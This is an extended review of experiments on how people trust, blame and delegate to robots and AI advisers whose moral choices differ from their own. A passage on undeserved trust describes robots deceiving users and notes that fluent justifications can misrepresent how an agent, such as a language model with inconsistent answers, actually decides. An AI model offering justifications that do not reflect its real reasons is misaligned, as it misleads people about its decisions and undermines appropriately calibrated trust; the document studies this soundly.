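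Another pair of studies covered a wider range of norms: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. In the first, 402 Americans watched videos in which either a robot or a woman, both called Ray, responded to a series of moral dilemmas. Each participant saw Ray either uphold the relevant norm every time or violate it every time. Participants generally considered a bad answer equally bad whether the robot or the woman gave it. Those who thought worse of the robot's answers also trusted it less, attributed less of a mind to it and rated its moral capacity lower.

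The results for the woman were similar, except on a yes-or-no question about whether Ray was "capable of morality or immorality". Bad answers were associated with more doubt about this for the robot, but not noticeably for the woman. People seem to assume that a human who chooses badly could have chosen well, and may not assume the same of a machine. This difference is tentative, because the researchers analysed the robot and the woman separately and did not test whether it was reliable. In the second study, where 92 people met Ray in person, bad answers were again associated with lower ratings of moral capacity and trust for both the robot and the woman, but not with the belief that Ray had less of a mind.

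The researchers measured participants' values beforehand by asking how much they would have to be paid to break each norm. They used the answers only to adjust their comparisons, not to identify who disagreed with Ray. When Ray violates one norm after another, this also looks more like bad character than different priorities.

Disagreement lowers trust, but none of these experiments shows that it alone lowers perceived moral competence. The lower capacity trust in the mine scenario and the lower moral agency ratings in the road scenario make it likely that some people also doubt the competence of a machine that ranks norms differently than they do. But participants trusted the adviser that always recommended killing a colleague as much as one they agreed with more, so people do not treat every answer they consider wrong as a sign that the adviser cannot think. A direct test would record each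 participant's view first, assign the agent's choice at random, and then ask separately whether the agent recognised both norms, whether it weighed them, and whether a reasonable person could rank them as it did. If people who disagreed with the agent answered yes to all three as often as people who agreed, disagreement would have lowered trust without lowering perceived competence.

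## How a justification changes blame and trust while the disagreement remains

A person who watches a robot leave the train on its track has to guess whether it has bad values, misread the situation or ranked the two norms differently. If the robot explains why it left the switch alone, and its explanation shows that it knew what was at stake, the person may blame it less or trust it more while still thinking that it should have diverted the train.

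### One decision, explained and justified

Suppose the robot says that it left the switch alone because a miner was working on the side rail. This is an explanation of why it acted as it did. If it adds that the miner was in no danger until someone touched the switch, and that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save others, it also gives a justification, because it names the norm that its choice upheld. In justifying itself, the robot accepts that it chose. If it instead said that the switch was jammed, it would be giving an excuse, because it would be denying that it had a choice.

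Philosophers distinguish the reasons that moved an agent from the reasons that favour what it did. An explanation is correct only if it gives the reasons that moved the agent. A justification can be convincing even if the reasons it gives played no part in the decision, so a robot could defend its choice well and still mislead people about how it chose.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), the experiment that PsyPost reported, defines justification more strictly. The norm that the agent cites must be strong enough to defensibly override the norm it broke. When a robot lies to spare a patient pain, for example, kindness may override honesty. Under this definition, the robot has given no justification to someone who would have diverted the train, because that person denies that the ban on killing outweighs four lives. Research on justification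 under disagreement needs the looser definition, in which the agent offers a norm and the listener may reject how the agent ranks it.

Whether a statement counts as an explanation or a justification also depends on the listener. "A miner was working on the side rail" states no norm, but most people can infer one. An experiment that compares this explanation with a full justification therefore measures only what the robot gains by stating the norm. It may understate how much people care about whether the robot had a moral reason at all.

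### The justification experiments

The main evidence comes from *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a preprint that reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Justifications reduced moral disapproval of a robot and restored its perceived trustworthiness more than explanations alone did. This held even when the robot's action directly contradicted the participant's moral view. The preprint concludes that people blame the robot for the particular act that broke a norm while still crediting it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

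*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, summarises a 2023 preprint in which Malle and Phillips reached much the same conclusion about robots in moral dilemmas. Robots kept more trust and received less blame when they appealed to moral principles, but not when they correctly stated the causes of their behaviour. The two preprints have such similar questions and results that they may share data, so it is safer not to count them as independent evidence.

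People often treat judges the way the preprint describes. A lawyer may say publicly that a ruling is wrong and still be content to argue the next case before the same judge, because the written opinion showed that the judge understood both sides. The robot's justification could work similarly. Blame depends partly on the agent's reasons, so a respectable reason can reduce it without changing anyone's view of what the robot should have done. The justification also shows that the robot recognised a relevant norm and can talk about it. Malle and Scheutz count such talk as part of moral competence, so some of the credit may be for the explanation rather than the decision.

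The claim that people still blame the robot while trusting it more is about individuals, so averages alone cannot establish it. For example, 100 people who would have diverted the train might each give the robot 50 points of blame out of 100 and 3.5 points of trust out of 7 when there is no justification. With a justification, average blame falls to 40 and average trust rises to 4.25. Everyone may have changed their ratings a little, which would support the claim. Or 75 people may not have changed theirs at all, while the other 25 lowered their blame to 10 and raised their trust to 6.5. The averages are the same, but in the second case hardly anyone combines substantial blame with greater trust.

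The 25 may have been persuaded that the robot was right. Their trust would then have recovered because the disagreement ended, which is a different effect from the one the preprint describes. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask participants before and after the justification what the robot should have done, and look at those who gave the same answer twice.

A reliable effect can be small. An experiment with 1,200 people, split equally between two conditions, would usually detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. That is smaller than the small difference in how people blame humans and robots at the switch.

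#### Other ways to repair trust

Most research on repairing trust in robots has compared replies other than justification. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, for example, covers apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, after both moral violations and poor performance. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) review this literature in *When Robots Say No* and describe its results as mixed. They cite a study by Esterwood and Robert in which robots committed several violations and tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None of these fully restored people's belief in the robot's integrity.

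Several of these replies work badly when moral norms conflict. If the robot apologises for leaving the switch alone, it implies that it should have diverted the train and killed the miner on the side rail. But if it had diverted the train, it would also have owed an apology for killing him. A denial would be false, and a promise to choose differently next time would alarm people who agreed with the choice. A justification lets the robot stand by its decision and still answer the person who objects.

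#### When naming the priority makes things worse

In the military task run by Kox and colleagues, the partner seemed less benevolent after it said openly that it put speed first. Stating a priority evidently does not help if the listener thinks it is a poor one.

Speed, though, is a weak reason to risk somebody's safety. A partner that had hurried to reach wounded soldiers might have done better. The findings from the justification experiments and the military task are compatible if a justification works only when the listener accepts the norm behind it as a serious moral concern, even if the listener ranks that norm lower than the robot does.

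Rosero and colleagues' results suggest that some acts have no such norm to justify them. They asked 498 participants to justify a robot's deception in one of three stories. Participants offered the fewest justifications for the housecleaning robot with the undisclosed camera. They were more evenly divided over a shop robot that claimed to be in pain while moving a heavy object, with 45 giving an explicit justification and 38 saying there was none. Since the participants wrote these justifications themselves, Rosero and colleagues caution that the same words might be less credible coming from the robot.

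### Would any fluent reason do?

The advantage of justifications over explanations is some evidence that people aren't reassured by just any articulate answer from a machine, since explanations are articulate too. But justifications tend to be longer and contain more moral vocabulary, which might account for the advantage. A better test would compare reasons that are equally fluent but differ in quality.

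Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, came close to such a test with robots that refuse requests. Each of their 120 participants watched four videos. In one setting, a student asks the robot for the answer to question 7. The robot either just says that it cannot give the answer, or also explains why by citing the circumstances (the student is taking an exam), its role (a good teacher does not hand out answers) or both. Participants then rated the robot on the same four aspects of trust as in the mine study with an adviser.

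Averaged over all the settings, each type of reason made the robot seem more reliable, capable and ethical than a bare refusal did. But some reasons did not help in settings where they made little sense. In an office, someone asked the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. When the robot replied that it should not give Riley commands in the workplace, it seemed no more reliable or capable than when it gave no reason. It did better when it said that Riley was its supervisor. In the exam room, mentioning the exam helped, but mentioning only the teacher's role did not. The reasons that did not help were still grammatical, relevant to the request and phrased in terms of what the robot should do, so fluency alone cannot explain why other reasons helped.

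Ratings of the robot as ethical are the exception. Giving reasons raised these ratings overall, and Wen and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on the setting. If weak reasons make a robot seem ethical as easily as good ones do, the sceptical reading could still be right about the part of trust that matters most in a moral disagreement. The experiment was probably too small to tell whether they do, because with 120 participants, each combination of setting and reply received about 30 ratings.

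Other experiments suggest that people attend to what a robot says. In a navigation study by Bai and Chen, which Webb and colleagues describe, a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that a robot's denials made people more uncomfortable than its apologies or offers of compensation.

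The effect of a justification can also depend on who gives it. Vonasch and coauthors studied a suspiciously generous offer of a cookie with two dollars, which the agent explained by saying that it had already eaten cookies with friends. Participants found this explanation implausible from a robot, though not from a human. This made them suspect hidden drawbacks, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often. The study didn't involve a conflict between norms, but its result may still matter for moral justifications. A robot that says it could not live with itself after killing the miner may be trusted less than one that says killing him would be wrong.

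### Would politeness do?

Wen and colleagues' results do not easily fit the idea that people reward a justification for the respect it shows to the person questioning the decision. All the refusals in their study were equally plain in tone, and a longer answer did not help when its reason was unconvincing. Extra politeness can also count against a robot. Hanson and colleagues cite work by Jackson, Wen and Williams in which a robot became less likeable when its politeness did not match the seriousness of what someone had asked it to do.

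Warmth is harder to rule out as an explanation than politeness. Some of Hanson and colleagues' participants preferred a moral refusal because it sounded compassionate, and one wrote that it was "showing the most human emotion". They may have liked the robot for seeming to care about the victim, without thinking much about its principles.

An experiment could separate the effects of warmth and moral content by varying each independently. One robot would say curtly that killing an innocent person is wrong. Another would describe, gently and with evident regret, how it detected the miner and calculated the train's path, but would name no norm. If people who disagreed with the choice trusted the curt robot more, the norm it stated would explain the difference.

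### When a refusal is a moral disagreement

*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that robots able to reason about norms will inevitably receive commands that would cause harm, and need to be able to reject them. When a robot refuses a command, it and the person often do not disagree about morality, even though the refusal looks like an open disagreement.

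Hanson and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password. She presumably knows this is wrong and wants to do it anyway. If the robot refuses because its arms are too weak, it takes no moral position. If Alice had asked for the backpack because she believed it was hers, the robot could settle the matter by telling her whose it was. A refusal expresses a moral disagreement only when the person knows the relevant facts and sincerely thinks a different norm should come first. The repairman in the mine would have such a disagreement with the robot if he ordered it to divert the train and it refused to kill the man on the side rail.

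Participants in the refusal experiments also watched somebody else make the request, so they were free to side with the robot. Their approval of a principled refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the person being refused would react.

#### Norms, inability or both

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 Americans videos of a person asking a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who was asleep. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which made nine different requests. Each participant saw three of them and, after each one, saw four possible refusals and chose the one they preferred.

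| Reason given in the preferred refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 | 45.4% |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43.3% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4.5% |
| No reason | 20 | 6.9% |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason. The pattern hardly changed with how harmful or difficult the act was. Even for throwing, which the instructions had described as nearly impossible for the robot, only 5 of 97 choices gave inability alone as the reason. People who wanted both reasons often said the robot should disclose everything relevant, or that mentioning its limits would discourage further requests. People who wanted only the moral reason tended to think the robot's ability to aim was irrelevant.

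A robot that mentions only its weak aim implies that it would throw the coffee if it could throw better. Wen and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that refuses to steal something because the trip would be noisy during quiet hours, which implies that stealing at noon would be fine. They use the same idea to explain why the teacher's role was a poor reason in the exam room. It suggested that a robot with a different role might have given the answer. They draw on the philosopher David Danks, who argues that appropriate trust rests on beliefs about what an agent would do in other circumstances.

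This may also be why a justification helps in the mine. Knowing only that a miner was on the side rail, nobody can tell whether the robot would have diverted the train onto an empty track, or sacrificed the miner to save forty people instead of four. A stated norm narrows the possibilities, even for people who reject it, although they also learn that the robot will probably disappoint them again.

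Nearly everyone thought that pouring hot coffee on a sleeping person was wrong (6.55 out of 7 on average), so a robot that refused to do it was not really disagreeing with them. The average rating for requests involving the empty cup was 4.73, with a standard deviation of almost 2, so some participants must have seen them as fairly harmless. A robot that calls such a prank wrong disagrees with those people, if only mildly. Yet 84 of the 97 choices for the empty cup included the moral reason. Hanson and colleagues do not report separately what the participants who saw little harm chose, and they measured which refusal people preferred, not how much they trusted or blamed the robot. Participants also saw all four refusals together, which may have made a missing moral reason more obvious than it would be in conversation.

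### How trust recovers after an explained refusal

Webb and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during a mission. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 at set points. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called. It told half the players only "I'm busy", and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both conditions it really was helping someone the player could not see, and it returned after 30 seconds.

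| Average trust | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Says that it must help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Hearing the reason for the refusal made little difference at first. Trust fell by 3.9 points among players who heard no reason and by 3.2 among those who did, and Webb and colleagues treat the two drops as comparable. By the end, players who had heard the reason had regained almost all the trust they had lost, and the others had regained about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally to the refusal and thought about the reason later.

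The robot's later behaviour may also have mattered. It came back and helped with several more fires, which would confirm the good impression left by the reason but might not fully remove the doubts left by "I'm busy". The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it suggests that studies measuring trust immediately after a justification could miss part of its effect or find an effect that later behaviour would undo.

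Players completed a 20-item trust questionnaire before and after the game, and its results were less clear. Scores fell by 6.35 points among players who heard no reason and by 5.79 among those who heard one. These drops are nearly the same size, so they are weak evidence of any difference between the groups. Webb and colleagues take them as a sign that the reason helped, because the first drop was statistically significant (p = 0.047) and the second was not (p = 0.090). On single items, players who heard the reason rated the robot higher after the game for integrity and for acting as part of the team, while the other players rated it lower on both.

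The reason worked as a justification in this game because everyone already knows the norm of helping a trapped person. Players probably didn't disagree morally with the robot. They objected because they didn't know about the person in the building, and few would have insisted on their own fire once they did. "I'm busy" is also rude as well as uninformative, so politeness could explain some of the difference between the two answers. A version that tested disagreement would tell every player about the evacuation and have the robot leave a task that some of them considered more urgent, such as a fire close to other people.

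### Trust that the agent does not deserve

If a justification can restore trust, it can also restore trust in a bad agent. When researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o about the trolley dilemma, it sometimes gave one answer and sometimes the other. Someone who received either answer with a principled defence would reasonably assume the model consistently held that view, and might trust it more for a priority it doesn't have.

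The company that builds an agent could also write the agent's justifications. In Rosero and colleagues' experiment, about three quarters of the participants who read about the lie to the patient or the false claim of pain named only the robot as deceptive, although many of them mentioned that someone had programmed it. A company might therefore gain trust from a false justification and escape much of the blame when the falsehood was discovered. In the hidden camera case, however, 85% of participants also attributed the deception to someone besides the robot.

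Giving a bad reason did not help the office robot or the robot with the cookie, which suggests that people are not so easily fooled. But listeners can only judge whether a reason is plausible, not whether it is true. This protects them against clumsy justifications, which language models rarely produce.

Engineers can address the problem more directly by deriving the justification from the rules that produced the decision. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent whose rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. To answer a "why" question, the system compares what the agent did with what it could have done, checks both against the rules, and turns the relevant rule into an English sentence.

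Wen and colleagues' system is simpler. It stores norms as rules with conditions. For example, if Jesse is taking an exam and the robot is Jesse's teacher, the robot is forbidden to give Jesse answers. When Jesse asks for an answer, the system finds every norm that forbids giving it and whose conditions hold at that moment, and uses those norms to fill in a sentence template. The robot therefore cites only norms that led it to refuse.

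Even so, a true reason can mislead if the robot leaves out part of it, as the exam-room robot did when it mentioned only its role. This approach also requires an agent with explicit rules to consult. A language model does not store its norms as a readable list, so nobody can generate its justifications this way.

Some philosophers reply that people can trust a system whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain how it reached them. This is persuasive when someone can examine each decision before acting on it. For example, a hospital committee can assess a model's argument for giving a kidney to the younger patient without knowing what led the model to make it. The reply is less persuasive when the agent acts alone, because the next decision will depend on what actually drives the agent, which may be unrelated to the argument.

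Designers could also aim to restore less than full trust. Webb and colleagues recommend restoring enough for a team to keep working, partly because restoring trust fully could lead people to trust the agent too much. But designers still have to know how much trust the agent deserves, and they cannot judge that from a single justification.

But others can test the claim a justification makes. A robot that leaves the switch alone because killing an innocent person is wrong should also refuse to open the chute, and should give the same answer when someone reverses the order of the options. Myers and Everett's participants noticed this kind of inconsistency when they could compare an adviser's answers, and they distrusted the adviser whose verdict depended on a pillow. The person in the mine sees only one decision, but the robot's developers can test it on thousands of cases before anyone has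 to rely on its answers.

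## Shared reasons, shared decisions and willingness to delegate

Someone who wanted the train diverted may accept the robot's justification for leaving it alone and still not want that robot to make the decision next time. To rely on an agent, people need some idea of what it will decide next, which they can infer from both its past decisions and its stated reasons. The two usually support the same prediction, as they did for the advisers in Myers and Everett's first two studies.

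Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated shared reasons from shared decisions. In their example, a parent who puts family first asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion or keep more time with the children. An adviser has decision alignment if it recommends the option that the person's values favour, here keeping the family time. It has reason alignment if, whatever it recommends, it argues from the values the person puts first, here care for the children. The table gives one reply of each kind.

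| | Keep the family time | Take the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Argues from care for the children | Being present is how you care for them | The extra money is how you will care for them in the long run |
| Argues from career success | Saying no now keeps you free for a bigger offer | The new post is your next step up |

A chatbot that recommends the promotion for the children's sake prioritizes the same norm as the parent but disagrees about what to do. They differ over what caring for children requires, which is partly a question of fact. Most disagreements about the mine are instead about which norm comes first.

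### Three advisers built from each person's values

Park and colleagues recruited 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how similar they were to each one. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight each participant gave to ten basic values, such as benevolence (care for people close to you), achievement, security and self-direction.

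Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas written as messages to a chatbot. Each dilemma involved a conflict between two of these values. In one, the writer must choose between a best friend's thirtieth birthday party and preparing for a presentation on Monday. Others involve a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, a boss who insists on paying for dinner, and an art residency that would mean leaving the job that supports a family.

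Three chatbots answered every dilemma, each keeping the same role throughout. For a participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the fully aligned chatbot recommended going to the party because the friend needed support. The decision-aligned chatbot also recommended going, but its reason was that keeping demanding commitments builds a reputation. The reason-aligned chatbot recommended staying at home because a friendship suffers when someone turns up too exhausted to be warm. Participants read the three replies side by side and chose which chatbot they would want to ask if they faced such a decision themselves.

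Participants then considered the same advisers for six new tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job candidates should advance. Without seeing what any adviser would say, they chose which one, if any, they would consult on each task and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice. For each message, they either chose an adviser to draft a reply, which they could edit, or said they would write it themselves.

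| | Fully aligned | Decision only | Reasons only | Declined all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask, after reading the replies | 31% | 29% | 40% | not an option |
| Would consult on a new task | 38% | 30% | 31% | 12% |
| Would let it draft a reply | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Would let it act | 34% | 35% | 32% | 38% |

(The first three columns leave out choices to decline. For the new tasks, they follow from the published differences between advisers.)

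In the first round, the reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points and the decision-aligned one by 10.1, and neither lead is likely to be due to chance. In the new tasks, the difference between the reason-aligned and fully aligned advisers shifted by 12.9 points in favour of the latter. Park and colleagues suggest that people who want advice may welcome an alternative based on their own values, but pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when considering whether to delegate a task to it.

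### Did participants want to hear the other side?

Participants may have produced the first result by looking only at the recommendations and ignoring the reasons. If they had picked the option their values favoured 60% of the time, and chosen at random between the two advisers that recommended it, each of those advisers would have been chosen 30% of the time and the reason-aligned adviser 40%. The actual figures were 31%, 29% and 40%.

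When two advisers made the same recommendation, sharing the participant's reasons gained an adviser only about two points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Some participants may not have noticed the difference in reasons. Before the study, 42 other people checked the replies and could usually identify the value a single reply argued from. But when they compared replies with the same recommendation, they rated the reasons only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different).

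A fourth adviser could have shown whether the reasons mattered by recommending the less favoured option for the less favoured reasons, such as skipping the party to perform well on Monday. The reason-aligned adviser should easily beat this one if participants chose it for its reasons, but the two should do about equally well if participants just liked the option. Park and colleagues wrote such replies but did not show them to the participants whose values the replies opposed.

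It is also unclear how many participants disagreed with the reason-aligned adviser. Park and colleagues used the values questionnaire to infer which option each of the 121 participants favoured, and did not ask them what they would do. They acknowledge that the inferred option may differ from the one a participant would choose, much as principles and verdicts differed in Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's experiments.

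The sample makes the problem worse because 107 of the 121 participants put care for others above personal success. In the four dilemmas that set these values against each other, the reason-aligned adviser therefore usually recommended the more self-interested option on unselfish grounds. In one dilemma, a pianist's friend pays other performers at her charity events but expects the pianist to play for free. The adviser recommends charging a fee because unspoken resentment would harm the friendship. Plenty of caring people would charge a fee. They would agree with both this adviser's decision and its reasons, and would disagree with the decision of the "fully aligned" adviser.

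Two details fit this reading. The preference for the reason-aligned adviser was stronger in these four dilemmas than in the other four. And when participants explained why they liked one adviser best overall, ten who chose the reason-aligned one, twelve who chose the decision-aligned one and nine who chose the fully aligned one wrote that the adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices.

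Participants also had to choose someone in the first round, even if they would rather have asked nobody. This probably matters less, because when participants could decline to consult anyone, they did so in only 12% of choices.

#### The shift towards full alignment

The 12.9-point shift is weaker evidence than it looks. Among the 114 people who accepted an adviser for at least one new task, the reason-aligned adviser went from about 7 points ahead of the fully aligned one in the first round to 6 points behind in the new tasks. Over half of the shift is therefore the disappearance of the earlier preference. The fully aligned adviser's new lead is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.19), as is every other difference between advisers in the new tasks.

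The fully aligned adviser's lead over the reason-aligned adviser was 6.7 points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting and 1.6 for acting. If people cared more about an adviser's decisions when it had more control, the lead should have been largest for acting. Most of the change had already appeared between the first round and the consulting question, although both asked whom participants would turn to for advice.

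The information they had did change. They could read each reply in the first round, but in the second they had to guess from memory or open a recap of what each adviser had decided. That reminder of decisions could itself have drawn attention away from reasons. Park and colleagues say the two parts differed in too many ways to attribute the shift to autonomy alone.

### Preferring an agent that would decide as you would

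Some studies ask people what they would choose instead of guessing. In 2026, Armbruster and colleagues reported that participants' own moral choices predicted whether they preferred a human or an artificial decision-maker. Participants may have based this preference partly on which one they expected to agree with them. According to the University of Kent, people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans, so someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might expect more agreement from a machine.

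But the link is a correlation. People who are comfortable with calculating outcomes might favour both sacrificial choices and machines, without expecting the machine to agree with them. To test this, researchers would need to tell participants what each decision-maker is going to choose. If people prefer machines because they expect them to agree, they should then prefer whichever decision-maker will make the choice they favour, and care less whether it is a person or a machine.

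Preferences can also change between tasks, so it matters when researchers measure them. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which 24 students searched a series of sites with advice from an intelligent agent. Before each of three missions, the students moved a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. After every site, they rated their trust in the agent, and the researchers recorded whether they had agreed with its recommendation. Unlike Park's design, this one lets researchers distinguish between sharing the agent's general priority and agreeing with it about a particular site.

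#### Shared priorities in medical triage

The stakes are higher in medical triage, where medics decide which casualties to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage cases that often have no right answer. Each possible answer reflects a high or low level of some attribute of the decision-maker, such as risk aversion. Two medics who agree on all the facts can therefore choose differently, and researchers can set an AI to choose like either of them.

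Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise two sets of triage experiments from 2025. Summerville and colleagues found that both members of the public and military triage experts were more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate decisions to it, if they thought it made medical decisions the way they would. Both Summerville's group and McVay's found that participants also trusted the AI more, and delegated more to it, when its ethical priorities matched their own.

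These findings concern delegation itself, and some of the participants were experts who make such decisions in their work. They suggest that people trust an agent less, and delegate less to it, when they disagree with it about priorities. The result for *perceived* similarity is weaker evidence, because people who already trust an AI may assume that it thinks as they do.

Trust in triage also depends on more than similar values. *Who is more trustworthy?* found that people trusted a human triage doctor more than an AI one, partly because the human felt psychologically closer, and that they trusted a more humanlike AI about as much as the human. A patient could feel close to a friendly system that ranks patients in a way the patient would reject.

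Sharing a person's priorities does not make an agent good at its job. An AI that ranks casualties by the same criteria as a medic can still misjudge who is losing blood fastest. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, take earlier experiments as a hint that people trust an AI more appropriately when its values resemble theirs. But appropriate trust includes distrusting the AI when it is wrong, and a medic who recognises their own priorities in its ranking may be less inclined to check the rest of its work.

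#### Wanting an AI that reasons like a person

Keswani and colleagues argue that many people want an AI to reach its decisions the way they would if they had enough time and information. They asked 150 Americans to compare three equally accurate systems. One could not explain how it reached its decisions. The other two explained themselves accurately, but one used reasoning that could feel foreign, while the other's reasoning mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

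A clear majority preferred the third system in five of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants were least likely to prefer any system for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. The researchers also asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Most participants considered accuracy essential, and over a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information.

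The descriptions probably influenced the answers, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. A thoughtful person may also rank norms quite differently from the participant. For example, someone who wants a kidney to go to the patient with more dependents might hear a humanlike argument for giving it to the younger patient. The survey shows that people like recognisable reasoning in moral matters, but not how much they would still like it if they rejected the decision it led to. Park's reason-aligned adviser was meant to combine such reasoning with a decision the participant rejected.

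### Asking is not the same as letting it act

The clearest result in Park's study is that participants declined all three advisers more often in choices about acting (38%) than in choices about consulting (12%). The gap was 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. Both kinds of choice involved the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain it. However, both questions appeared on the same screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently.

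Refusals to draft came in between, at 27%, but this figure is harder to compare because the drafting question used different situations.

People have good reasons to treat an AI adviser differently from an AI agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that when someone delegates a whole task, the system may also plan it and carry it out. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) adds that the user then has to judge whether the agent should have acted at all, as well as whether it acted correctly. For example, a user who gets a poor draft of an apology to a friend loses only a minute, but can't take the apology back if the agent has already sent it.

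The risk of moral disagreement also grows with each decision you delegate. Suppose an adviser would choose as you would in nine cases out of ten. If you only consult it, you can ignore its advice when you disagree. If you let it act in six cases, each with the same independent risk, the chance that it makes at least one choice you would have rejected is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves a more general result. It considers a person, the principal, who is uncertain about an agent and must choose whether to delegate to it. The principal should be willing to hand over *every* decision only if the agent's values are almost identical to their own. Intuitively, any difference in values, however small, would lead the two to favour different options in some decision. Delegating a particular decision may require much less agreement, since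 people with quite different values often favour the same option. For example, the parent might safely let the chatbot book the dentist.

Fear of disagreement doesn't seem to explain most of the refusals in Park's study, though. People declined even the adviser that was supposed to share both their decisions and their reasons. Twenty-eight of the 121 participants refused to let any adviser act in any of the six tasks, and they account for about three fifths of all refusals to let an adviser act. These people seem to object to delegation itself. The refusal rate also depended little on who would bear the consequences. It was 37% for personal messages and 40% for decisions that affected others, such as removing posts from a forum.

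People with firmer priorities were more reluctant to consult an adviser or let one draft. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how far apart they had rated the competing values. Refusals to consult rose from 5% in the lowest third to 17% in the highest, and refusals to let an adviser draft rose from 16% to 41%. Perhaps someone who knows which value comes first sees less to gain from advice. Firmer priorities were not reliably linked to refusals to let an adviser act.

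All of these choices were hypothetical, and experience might change them. *DoubleAgents* (2025) studied people who used a system that handled scheduling and emails. Their comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, which they explained by saying that its behaviour had become more predictable. They also became more comfortable letting it send first invitations, but not clarifying emails. This was office work with little moral content, so the gain may not carry over to moral decisions.

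### Machines that decide, advise or check

An older line of research examines whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray described machines without saying which norm the machines would put first. In the first study, participants rated how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

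Several of the other studies used the case of a child who needs a risky operation, which could save him from paralysis but might kill him. Participants considered it less acceptable for a computer called HealthComp to decide than for a doctor, even when they knew the decision had turned out well (2.71 against 3.43). When 100 people could choose who should decide, 4 picked HealthComp, 32 picked the doctor alone, and 64 picked the doctor with HealthComp's advice. As in Park's study, most people were willing to hear a machine's advice, but far fewer were willing to let it decide.

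The difference in scale between the two studies does not necessarily mean that people have since become comfortable with delegation. Apologies and forum posts are less serious than a child's operation, and Park's participants chose between an AI and themselves rather than between an AI and a doctor.

Bigman and Gray also varied how often each decision-maker succeeded. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95%, 72% did. With equal success rates, even a slight preference for humans is enough to make someone choose the doctor, so the 7% doesn't necessarily mean participants were intensely hostile to HealthComp. The 72% suggests that a 20-point advantage in success rate outweighed most people's preference for a human.

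That advantage depended on a direct comparison. Other participants, who read about only one decision-maker, did not find an expert machine reliably more acceptable than an average one.

Success rates also help little when people disagree about norms. Everyone wants the child to live and to walk, so a better record is a good reason to prefer the machine. But at the switch in the mine, people disagree about what counts as success. If a robot always saves the larger number, some people will think its record is perfect, while others will think it has killed someone each time.

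#### When people have already set the rule

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) considered AI in a more limited role, applying moral standards rather than setting them. In the paper's fifth experiment, 302 people read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour but could save money by being lax about it. Half read that the company had already committed to outside standards and needed someone to apply them. The rest read that it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would produce the more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

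People were more willing to have the AI apply the standards (an average of 46.9) than set them (34.5), but even for applying them, they did not prefer the AI to the human. The answers were so spread out that 46.9 is indistinguishable from an even split.

The first four experiments did find an advantage for the AI. In the first, participants were more willing to buy running shoes when an AI, rather than an executive, checked that the manufacturer met ethical standards (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). But the company had a financial incentive to be lax, so the executive had an obvious conflict of interest. The preference for the AI disappeared in the experiment with Everett, who did not have an executive's job title. The conflict of interest may explain the difference, but this is only a guess because the two experiments also used different questions.

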